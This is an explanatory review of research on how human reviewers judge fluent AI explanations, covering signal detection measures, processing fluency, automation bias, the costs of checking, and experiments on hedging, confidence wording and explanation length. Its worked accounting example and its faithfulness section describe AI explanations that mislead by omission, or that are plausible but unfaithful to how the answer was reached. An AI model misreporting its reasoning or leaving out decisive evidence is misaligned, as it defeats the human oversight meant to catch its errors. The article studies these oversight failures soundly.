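# How human reviewers judge fluent AI explanations, and whether they detect errors and bias

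## What reviewers are asked to judge, and how detection is measured

A language model, a computer program that writes text, usually gives reasons for its answers, and these tend to read well whether or not the answer is right. Organisations that use language models for serious work therefore often have a person review the answer and the reasons and decide whether to use them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that laws and ethical guidelines around the world now call for human oversight in high-risk settings. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human does not by itself produce better outcomes. Whether reviewers catch mistakes is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the type of mistake and how detections are counted.

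### One explanation, three possible flaws

Suppose customers owe a company $40 million at the end of the year. Some of them will never pay, so the accountants must estimate the loss in advance; they call this estimate an allowance. An AI system proposes $1.2 million and adds an explanation (invented for this example):

Customers failed to pay 2.9% of what they owed last year and 3.1% the year before. The largest customer, which owes $9 million, paid every invoice on time through September. An allowance of $1.2 million, or 3% of the $40 million outstanding, is in line with this record.

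The simplest error an explanation can contain is a factual one. If last year's true figure was 4.9% and the explanation gives a different number, anyone who opens the ledger will see the mistake.

The reasoning can also be wrong when every figure is right. Suppose the last sentence were "Losses this year will therefore not exceed 3%." An average loss of 3% over two past years doesn't limit this year's loss, and the loss in one of those years was above 3%. A reader can catch this error without the ledger by thinking about whether the conclusion follows.

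In another version of the case, the original wording stands and every figure is correct. But according to a November letter also in the company's file, the largest customer has missed its October payment and hired insolvency advisers. That customer owes seven and a half times the whole allowance. The sentence about September is still true, and so is the last sentence, since 3% is in line with the record described. But most readers will wrongly conclude that the largest customer is sound.

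A reviewer who checks the explanation sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong, because the problem is a letter that the explanation never mentions. Only someone who goes back to the file, or asks what else should be there, will find it. Fact-checking research calls this misleading content. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines it as factually correct content with an implied meaning that is false or unsupported, and counts whatever human readers would typically infer as part of that meaning. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of checking by formal logic, accepts that this limits what such methods can do, since splitting a text into small claims can preserve the truth of each and still lose what the whole implied. Within that limit, the methods can do very well. The survey reports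 that VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with filed data, accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while rival methods accepted between 6 and 92. A tool like VeriFin is suited to catching a wrong loss rate, but not the missing letter.

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, recommend that evaluators split a text into atomic facts (statements small enough to check individually) so that smooth prose doesn't influence their judgment of its content. This should help them catch a wrong figure, but not an omission. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) likewise argues that fine-grained fact checks are poorly equipped to detect "montage-style" lies, which arrange true statements so that they mislead. To catch an omission, the checker has to compare the text with its full context. *What's Left Unsaid?*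 (2026), a study of news previews, found that openly available AI models often failed to make that comparison. The study didn't test people, though they face the same task.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

Fluency is how easily a reader can take in a text, whether or not it is true. Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be right. For example, "will not exceed" sounds more certain than "is in line with", but the choice of wording doesn't change how likely the customers are to pay.

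Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what determined the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) notes that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. Suppose the AI system arrived at 3% by copying last year's allowance, and the loss rates it cited played no part. The explanation would be just as plausible but unfaithful, and a reader couldn't tell from the text. Experimenters have produced such explanations on purpose. The opposite case, a faithful report of bad reasoning, gets less attention. It would occur if the system really did infer a ceiling on losses from a two-year average and the explanation laid out that step. Faithfulness therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, and a plausible explanation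 may be unfaithful, support a wrong answer, or both.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that developers train language models in ways that favour plausibility, so the models' explanations of themselves are "plausible by default". But the two properties need not conflict. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them, although the sample was small and an AI model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility. Some researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between an output and the text the user supplied, a confusion that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes. An explanation could be faithful in that sense, agreeing with every document in the company's file, and still misreport where the 3% came from.

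Embedded bias is a systematic slant in an AI system's outputs that its explanations do not disclose. The system may present one-sided evidence, or it may make undisclosed use of a person's group, as when a lending system marks down applicants of one ethnicity and the explanation mentions only income. Leaving out bad news about a customer is an error if it happens once and an embedded bias if it happens in file after file. A reviewer who sees only one explanation therefore can't tell whether an omission is an error or an embedded bias.

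Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. These are outcomes, and one possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to use automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. An accountant who accepts the $1.2 million without opening the file may well show automation bias. One who finds the November letter, thinks hard about it and wrongly decides that the customer will recover has also overrelied, but for a different reason.

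### Auditors and other reviewers

A reviewer is anyone whose job, or whose task in an experiment, is to judge an AI output before somebody uses it. An auditor is a professional who examines an organisation's accounts or, in internal audit, its controls and processes. Auditors increasingly use AI in their own work. When they do, they are mainly judging the client's estimate, and the AI explanation is one piece of evidence about it, along with the ledger, the correspondence and what the managers say. Auditors also have a duty to exercise professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically.

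The two settings call for different scoring. A reviewer has to judge whether the output is flawed, while an auditor has to judge whether the accounts are wrong, and an allowance may be adequate even if the explanation for it gives a false loss rate. An auditor can also ask for more evidence, such as the November correspondence, whereas a volunteer in an online study often has only what is on the screen. A finding from one setting is therefore only a reason to look for the same thing in the other.

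### Hits, false alarms and the acceptance threshold

To measure detection, researchers need cases whose right answer they already know, so they usually plant the errors themselves. They can then analyze reviewers' judgments with signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, such as hearing a faint tone. The theory applies to any task in which someone must tell two kinds of thing apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection among its examples.

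In signal detection terms, a flawed explanation is the signal, and flagging an explanation is a "yes" response. The hit rate H is the share of flawed explanations that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound ones flagged. The theory assumes that every explanation raises some doubt. Flawed ones raise more on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags any explanation that raises more doubt than a certain threshold. Moving the threshold raises or lowers H and F together, so catching more flaws with fewer false alarms requires reducing the overlap.

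Two numbers separate these things:

- Discrimination, d' = z(H) − z(F), is the distance between the average doubt that flawed and sound explanations raise.
- The acceptance threshold, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is the distance of the reviewer's cut-off from the midpoint between those two averages.

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The formulas follow from setting the average doubt at 0 for sound explanations and d' for flawed ones, with the cut-off at k and a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. Then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d' − k, so z(H) − z(F) = d'. The midpoint between the two averages is d'/2, so the cut-off's position relative to it is c = k − d'/2, which equals −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A reviewer with a d' of 0 cannot tell flawed explanations from sound ones,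 and a reviewer with a positive c leans towards accepting them.

Now let three reviewers read the same 200 explanations, of which 20 are flawed.

| Reviewer | Flawed flagged (of 20) | Sound flagged (of 180) | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| B | 8 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.51 | 1.01 | 90.5% | 92.5% |
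| C | 8 | 18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 85.0% | 87.0% |

Suppose A is one reviewer in January, and B and C are two ways she might look by June. In both cases she catches 8 flaws where she used to catch 12. As B, she tells flawed explanations from sound ones about as well as before (1.51 against 1.53), but she has become more accepting and needs half a standard deviation more doubt before she objects. As C, she has lost a third of her discrimination because flawed explanations now look more like sound ones to her. She flags exactly as many sound explanations as in January, so her cut-off k is still 1.28. Her c has risen because it is measured from the midpoint between the flawed and sound distributions, which has moved.

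B and C need different remedies. B might need only an instruction to object more readily. The same instruction would give C more hits but also many more false alarms, so C needs better evidence or more knowledge. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in their threshold, and this finding led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors' discrimination had declined. The fake-ID experiment *You shall not pass* found a pattern similar to B's. When mismatched IDs were rarer, the participants' threshold moved, and the experiment detected no effect on d'.

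### What accuracy, agreement and trust leave out

B is the most accurate of the three, with 181 right decisions out of 200, although she missed 12 of the 20 flawed explanations. Sound explanations outnumber flawed ones nine to one, so the 11 false alarms she avoids outweigh the 4 extra flaws she misses. Someone who accepted all 200 unread would score 90% and beat A. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* with a doctor who achieves 99% accuracy on a disease that affects 1% of people by never diagnosing it.

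In a real experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the groups that saw a recommendation than in the unaided group, so they needed less evidence to declare a theme present. People who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their thresholds were no more stable. Word puzzles are very different from accounting estimates, so the study is best taken as proof that accuracy can hide such a shift.

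Agreement with the AI is the share of outputs that a reviewer accepts. It rises from 85% for reviewer A to 92.5% for B, which shows that something changed but not what kind of change it was. For C it is 87%, only two points above A, although C's discrimination is a third lower. A fourth reviewer who flagged 12 flawed and 14 sound explanations would also have 87% agreement, but with a d' of 1.67. Measuring only overreliance, the acceptance of flawed explanations, doesn't distinguish B from C either, because each accepts 12 of the 20 flawed explanations.

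The hit rate is also misleading on its own because it leaves out false alarms. Robson and colleagues gave difficult fingerprint pairs to 44 professional examiners and 44 novices. The examiners recognised 77% of the matching pairs and the novices 70%, but the novices also declared a match for 52% of the non-matching pairs, compared with 12% for the examiners. From the pooled counts, d' is about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices.

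Self-reported trust measures detection even less directly. If A, B and C each rate their trust in the AI from 1 to 7, the ratings don't show which explanations they flagged, and C, who does not know that she has got worse, may well give the same rating as in January. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. They also found that 9 of 19 papers sampled from leading medical journals used agree-or-disagree scales to assess whether AI output was correct and complete. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that the trust people report differs from how they rely on a system.

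### Conditions on using d' and c

Studies define a hit differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice, counted only where the person initially disagreed with the AI. If these definitions are applied to all 200 of Reviewer A's cases, without that restriction, her hit rate is 0.90 and her false-alarm rate is 0.40. Her d' is still 1.53, but her c changes from 0.51 to −0.51. In Benk and Miller's study, the signal is a theme in a puzzle, so c measures readiness to see a theme and only indirectly measures readiness to accept the AI's advice.

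The formulas also assume that doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for flawed and sound cases. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that plain yes-or-no answers cannot test this, and that the assumption of equal spread is especially suspect. With only 20 flawed cases, each d' in the table has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so in a real study the gap between A and C could be due to chance. Robson and colleagues advise using equal numbers of signal and noise cases, and as many as practical. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also makes flaws far more common than a working reviewer would expect, and the fake-ID result suggests that this alone can shift the threshold.

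A hit rate also holds only for the kind of flaw that the researchers planted. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models caught over 99% of the bad recommendations, but they rejected more of the good ones when given longer accounts of the checking supposedly done. In the most susceptible model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. The models were always shown the review that exposed the error, so their near-perfect hit rate doesn't show how often an error would be caught when the evidence is missing from the screen, as it is for anyone who reads about the punctual customer and never sees the November letter. Unfair outputs are harder to score because, as Langer and colleagues argue, someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

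## Psychological theory: why readable text is believed and automated advice goes unchecked

A reviewer may accept the $1.2 million allowance because the explanation reads smoothly, or because the system that wrote it is usually right and she has stopped looking for its mistakes. Or she may have decided that opening the file would probably waste her time. Researchers have a theory for each reason, but they developed these theories mainly through experiments with short statements, flight simulators and mazes.

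### How easy reading turns into belief

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in information. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews evidence that this feeling affects judgment separately from content. People like things more and think statements more likely to be true when perceiving them feels easy.

According to the theory, a reader who finds a text easy to read feels that ease, usually without thinking about it. She attributes the feeling to what the text says, although it may come from the typeface. She has learned from experience to associate ease with truth, perhaps because facts she has seen before are easier to take in, so she judges the content more likely to be true.

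A reader can misjudge why a message feels easy to process, because many sources of ease have nothing to do with truth. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between text and background, the font, legible handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent as such sources.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether the contrast between text and background affects whether people believe a statement. They asked 229 students to judge the truth of 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the chance rate, and the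 easier-to-read ones true significantly more often.

The effect of legibility was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues estimated at 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies. Two bell curves 0.13 standard deviations apart overlap by about 95%, so legibility alone would seldom change a reader's mind about a particular statement, and would matter mostly when the reader was undecided.

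A readable colour makes true and false statements easier to read by the same amount. In signal detection terms, it should therefore lower the threshold for accepting a statement without changing how well people tell true statements from false ones. A reviewer influenced by colour would resemble Reviewer B, the more accepting of the two. Fluent AI prose should have the same effect, since right and wrong answers are both fluent.

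The effect should be weaker when readers already know the answer, such as where Osorno is, or realise that the colour is making the text easy to read. People can even learn the opposite association. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to connect high fluency with falsehood, and found the usual link harder to reverse when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast. But this learning needs feedback about which fluent statements were false, and an accountant may have to wait until next year to find out whether 3% was enough.

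Difficult text may also make people think harder. In four experiments, Alter et al. (2007) made text hard to read or had participants furrow their brows. These participants relied less on rules of thumb and superficial cues, and in one experiment they reasoned better about syllogisms. The researchers concluded that the feeling of difficulty prompts analytic thinking. If they are right, smooth prose makes its content seem truer and also gives readers no prompt to examine it. Their finding is contested, but the effect on perceived truth doesn't depend on it.

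Elangovan and colleagues apply this research to people who rate AI text. They describe mistaking fluency for truth as a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences how people judge separate qualities. They expect it to do the most harm when a rating requires close inspection, such as a rating of factual completeness. They base this argument on psychology and did not test it on raters.

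### Errors of omission and commission

Research on automation bias grew largely out of aviation, where computers took over much of the monitoring that crews used to do. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's instruction without verifying it or despite evidence against it.

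A reviewer checking the allowance can make both kinds of error. If she never looks for the November letter because the explanation raised no concern about the largest customer, she makes an error of omission. If she accepts a false loss rate with the ledger open beside her, she makes an error of commission. Both terms describe what the person does, so something the system leaves out becomes an error of omission only when the person misses it too.

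Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching for 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

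| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved overall performance, but students who had it missed about 14 times as many of the events it didn't announce as students without it. General inattention can't explain this, because students without the aid caught nearly all of the same events. Errors of commission, in which students followed the aid's wrong instructions, were even more common. Of the six wrong instructions, 23% of students followed all of them and only one student followed none.

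### Workload, rare errors and shared responsibility

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributes such lapses to complacency, which develops when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. A reviewer with thirty other explanations due by the end of the day may be distracted in the same way as the simulator participants were by the joystick task.

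Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive when errors are rare, because they check many times and find nothing. Rare errors can also shift their acceptance threshold, as in the fake-ID experiment. Reviewers may therefore check better AI systems less carefully. In *Human, all too human*, a legal analysis of language models, Carnat (2024) argues that purely technical fixes for invented facts could increase overreliance, because of automation bias and people's tendency to treat the systems as human.

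In another of Skitka's experiments, adding a second person made no detectable difference to either type of error. The experiment compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so they were not free to watch the screen. The result doesn't show that sharing the task made anyone worse, but Skitka cites evidence that it can. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes as they did alone.

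People can also hand responsibility to the machine. In the first simulator experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). They gave these answers after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

The experiment with pairs also suggests that the two errors have different causes. Students who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Someone who has heard about the bias can examine an instruction more carefully, but she has nothing to examine when the aid gives no instruction. A reviewer has the same problem when an explanation never mentions the November letter.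 Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests one cause for behaviour that has several, and training and new procedures address only some of them.

### When not checking is a reasonable choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits, perhaps subconsciously, and accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worth it. They reject the idea that overreliance is an inevitable feature of human thinking.

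They state this account in words, but a simple formula captures much of it. A reviewer checks when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of an error as she believes it to be, d is the chance that a check finds an existing error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking. (The letters d and c have nothing to do with the d' and c of signal detection.)

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds 60% of errors, and an uncaught error takes 300 minutes to fix. Checking saves time on average when the probability of an error, p, is above 10 ÷ (0.6 × 300), or 5.6%. A reviewer who believes that 8% of explanations are wrong expects a check to save 14.4 minutes, more than the 10 it takes, so she checks. If fluent prose lowers her estimate to 3%, the expected saving falls to 5.4 minutes and she stops checking.

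If the true rate was 8% all along, then over 100 explanations she saves 1,000 minutes of checking but lets through 4.8 errors that she would have caught, and these lose 1,440 minutes. Her choice was reasonable given what she believed, but it led to a net loss of more than seven hours.

The same formula covers the conditions that worsen automation bias. A heavy workload raises c. If a check delays other work and so takes 15 minutes of her time, the break-even value of p rises to 8.3%, and she stops checking even if she correctly estimates p at 8%. Rare errors lower p. Shared responsibility may lower L. A reviewer who bears only a third of the loss won't check unless p is above 16.7%.

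Her check is also worth less if she expects a colleague to check too. If the colleague would independently catch 60% of errors, her own check would catch only another 24%. At an error rate of 8%, that is worth 5.8 minutes, but the check takes 10 minutes. She therefore skips it, and if the colleague reasons the same way, neither of them checks.

Looking for missing information is harder to justify than checking a figure. If 10 minutes with the file would turn up something like the November letter only one time in ten, p would have to be above 33% for the search to be worthwhile. A reviewer could therefore be quite suspicious of an explanation and still reasonably decide not to look for what it leaves out.

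Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of turns. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

The results mostly followed the costs and benefits:

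- With only a suggestion to go on, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. A highlighted route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, where solving the puzzle unaided took most effort. It made no clear difference in easy mazes or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in medium ones.
- People accepted more wrong answers with written routes, which they had to trace turn by turn, than with highlighted ones.
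- Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.
- When participants could trade pay for help, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for a written one.

In a small exploratory study, the researchers turned the route blue where it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

### Where the theories conflict

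People caught more errors in the highlighted maze routes than in the written ones. This seems to contradict the fluency theory, which predicts that people would believe the highlighted routes more, even when they were wrong, because they were easier to take in. But the highlighted routes were also easy to verify, since a line through a wall is plain to see, so the maze results can't separate the effect of easy reading from that of easy checking. AI prose can be easy to read without being easy to verify. The explanation of the allowance takes half a minute to read, but it doesn't help the reviewer find the November letter any faster.

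Suppose someone rewrites a clumsy explanation in smooth prose and changes nothing else. The fluency theory predicts that reviewers will accept more explanations, both right and wrong. On the cost theory, the rewrite should matter only if it makes errors easier to spot or changes p, the reviewer's estimate of how likely errors are. Both theories could be right, since fluency could lower p and the lower p could lead the reviewer to stop checking, as in the worked example. Signal detection measures can help distinguish the effects. If fluency makes every explanation feel truer, only the reviewer's threshold should shift, as Reviewer B's did. If the reviewer stops opening the file, she has less evidence, so her discrimination should fall, as Reviewer C's did.

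If not checking is a choice, people should check more when more is at stake, and the maze bonuses had this effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) made some pilots in a flight simulator accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. When describing their decisions, the pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so reviewers' accounts of what they checked may also be unreliable.

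The student pilots' behavior is harder to explain with the cost theory. They thought about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, when only 6% were, so they underestimated its reliability. They also knew that the gauges were always right. With p at 18% and d close to 1, looking at a gauge is worthwhile whenever the harm from an error is more than about five and a half times the effort of looking. Yet they followed 65% of the wrong instructions. It is also unclear what they did with any effort they saved, since they tracked the target no better than students without the aid and reported trying just as hard.

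A defender of the cost theory can reply that errors had no consequences for these students, because they received their course credit regardless. That may well be true, but if researchers can choose L and c after seeing the results, they can call any failure to check reasonable. One way to measure the value of an explanation independently is to let participants trade pay for help, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

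### From short statements and cockpits to long explanations

These findings don't settle how people judge a page of AI reasoning. "Osorno is in Chile" is four words long and contains no argument. A long explanation may be easy to read because it is well organised, and good organisation can expose a bad inference as well as disguise one. For example, the claim that losses "will therefore not exceed 3%" is easy to reject partly because it is plainly worded. An effect of 0.13 standard deviations on single statements also can't be added up over forty sentences. Prior knowledge differs too, since an accountant knows far more about bad debts than most students know about obscure cities.

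The error rates of student pilots in the simulator can't serve as estimates for people reviewing explanations. The pilots could check the aid against instruments on the same screen that were always right, while an accountant has to rely on a ledger, some letters and managers' statements, which may conflict. The aid also gave instructions without reasons. The reasons in a written explanation could persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong answer or show her why it is wrong.

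Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, which have one correct exit, and designed every explanation so that it revealed the AI's mistake. They leave open whether their results extend to high-stakes work, generated text and decisions without a certain answer. Their explanations also had no equivalent of the missing letter.

The checking model fits embedded bias worst. Reviewers could see each error in these experiments by looking at a single case, but they can't see a systematic slant that way. For a reviewer who sees only one explanation, d is therefore close to zero, and by the formula another ten minutes on that explanation would not be worthwhile, however strongly the reviewer suspected bias.

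## Experiments on wording: fluency, length and expressed confidence

Other experiments use answers written by language models, so they resemble a reviewer's work more closely than experiments with mazes or cockpits do. They keep the question the same, vary the answer's wording, and measure how readily people accept it. Most participants answered quiz or exam questions outside their own field.

### Expressions of doubt

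A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in September 2023 on 404 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory, and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. Kim and colleagues took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

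One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and for a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The answers were otherwise identical.

| Group | Wrong AI answers accepted | Right AI answers rejected | Participants' answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% | 63.9% |
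| First-person hedges on half | 52.2% | 9.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 59.9% | 11.3% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | not applicable | not applicable | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy significantly, but the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers. The group that saw no AI answers was the most accurate, but the AI was unusually unreliable, giving wrong answers half the time. The separate results for right and wrong AI answers come from an exploratory analysis, so they are weaker evidence than the overall accuracy figures.

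Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so whether an answer was hedged was unrelated to whether it was wrong. In theory, a hedge should therefore have changed how readily people accepted an answer, but not how well they told right answers from wrong ones. This was roughly true within the first-person group. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, discrimination (d') was about 1.3 with or without a hedge, while the threshold for rejecting an answer (c) was about 0.6 for hedged answers and 0.8 for unhedged ones.

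But this group was also better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw no hedges (d' of 1.24 compared with 0.76). It rejected more wrong answers even without a hedge (43.6% compared with 33.0%). Perhaps seeing a few hedges made people more careful with the whole system. The averages behind these values have wide margins of error, so part of the difference may be chance.

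Small changes in wording can also affect reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore reflect only four judgments, but the gap between doubt and certainty is far too large to explain that way. Microsoft now includes first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

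### The risk from confident wrong answers

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, estimate how often confident wording leads to overreliance. They call this the overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = share of confidently worded answers that are wrong × share of confidently worded answers that people rely on

To find the first share, the researchers had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and add a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Crowdworkers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and software trained on those ratings scored the Llama models' phrases.

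To find the second, Rathi and colleagues used the method of *Rel-A.I* (2024). They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages, French, German and Japanese, and gave every participant 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Below each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the answer or look the question up later.

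| Language | Reliance on confident wording | Confident GPT-4o answers that were wrong | GPT-4o risk | Confident Llama-3.1-8B answers that were wrong | Llama-3.1-8B risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% | 37.98% | 25.20% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% | 62.68% | 34.19% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% | 76.79% | 47.53% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% | 69.64% | 54.95% |
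| Average | 65.42% | 14.38% | 9.36% | 61.77% | 40.47% |

On average, people relied on confident wording 65.42% of the time. The resulting risk of relying on a wrong answer is nearly 10% for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models, and about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest. Because the reliance rates are the same for both models, the fourfold gap comes entirely from how often their confident answers were wrong. In German, Llama-3.1-8B answered 23% of questions correctly, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its confident answers were wrong about as often as its answers in general, so its confident wording did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

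The formula assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That was bound to be true in this experiment, since nobody saw the answers. A reviewer who reads the whole answer may accept fewer wrong ones. If she accepted only 30% of GPT-4o's confident wrong answers in English, the risk would be 3.4% instead of 7.47%. Also, one of the two shares comes from exam questions and the other from geography questions, and people may treat these differently.

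The 7.47% applies only to confidently worded answers. These made up 42% of the English answers in which GPT-4o expressed some degree of certainty, so about 3% of those answers would be confident, wrong and relied on. GPT-4o added the requested certainty phrase to only 29% of its English answers, and Rathi and colleagues excluded the rest. People relied on plain answers such as "The answer is…" even more than on confident ones, so leaving out such phrases doesn't make an answer safer. The explanation of the $1.2 million allowance also has no such phrase.

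GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases about certainty expressed doubt. The same bilingual people nevertheless relied more on answers with any such phrase, including a hedge, in Japanese than in English. Readers may discount hedges in a language where hedging is customary. If so, they could also discount hedges from an English-language system that hedged every answer. Rathi and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which expressing a medium level of uncertainty increased trust.

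### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied length and expressed confidence together. They asked 179 people in the United States to estimate the probability that an AI answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers, either from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to exam questions, or from GPT-4o mini to trivia questions.

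The answers came in nine versions, combining three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words.

With all three models, people were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. They were also more confident in longer explanations. The comparison between long and short explanations had a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it made none.

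Longer explanations made people more accepting, as Reviewer B became, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the evidence modestly favoured no real difference. If doubt follows the equal-spread model behind d', these values correspond to a d' of about 0.14 and 0.25.

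In an earlier experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers did this far better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. In a simulation, matching the wording of the explanations to these probabilities narrowed the gap.

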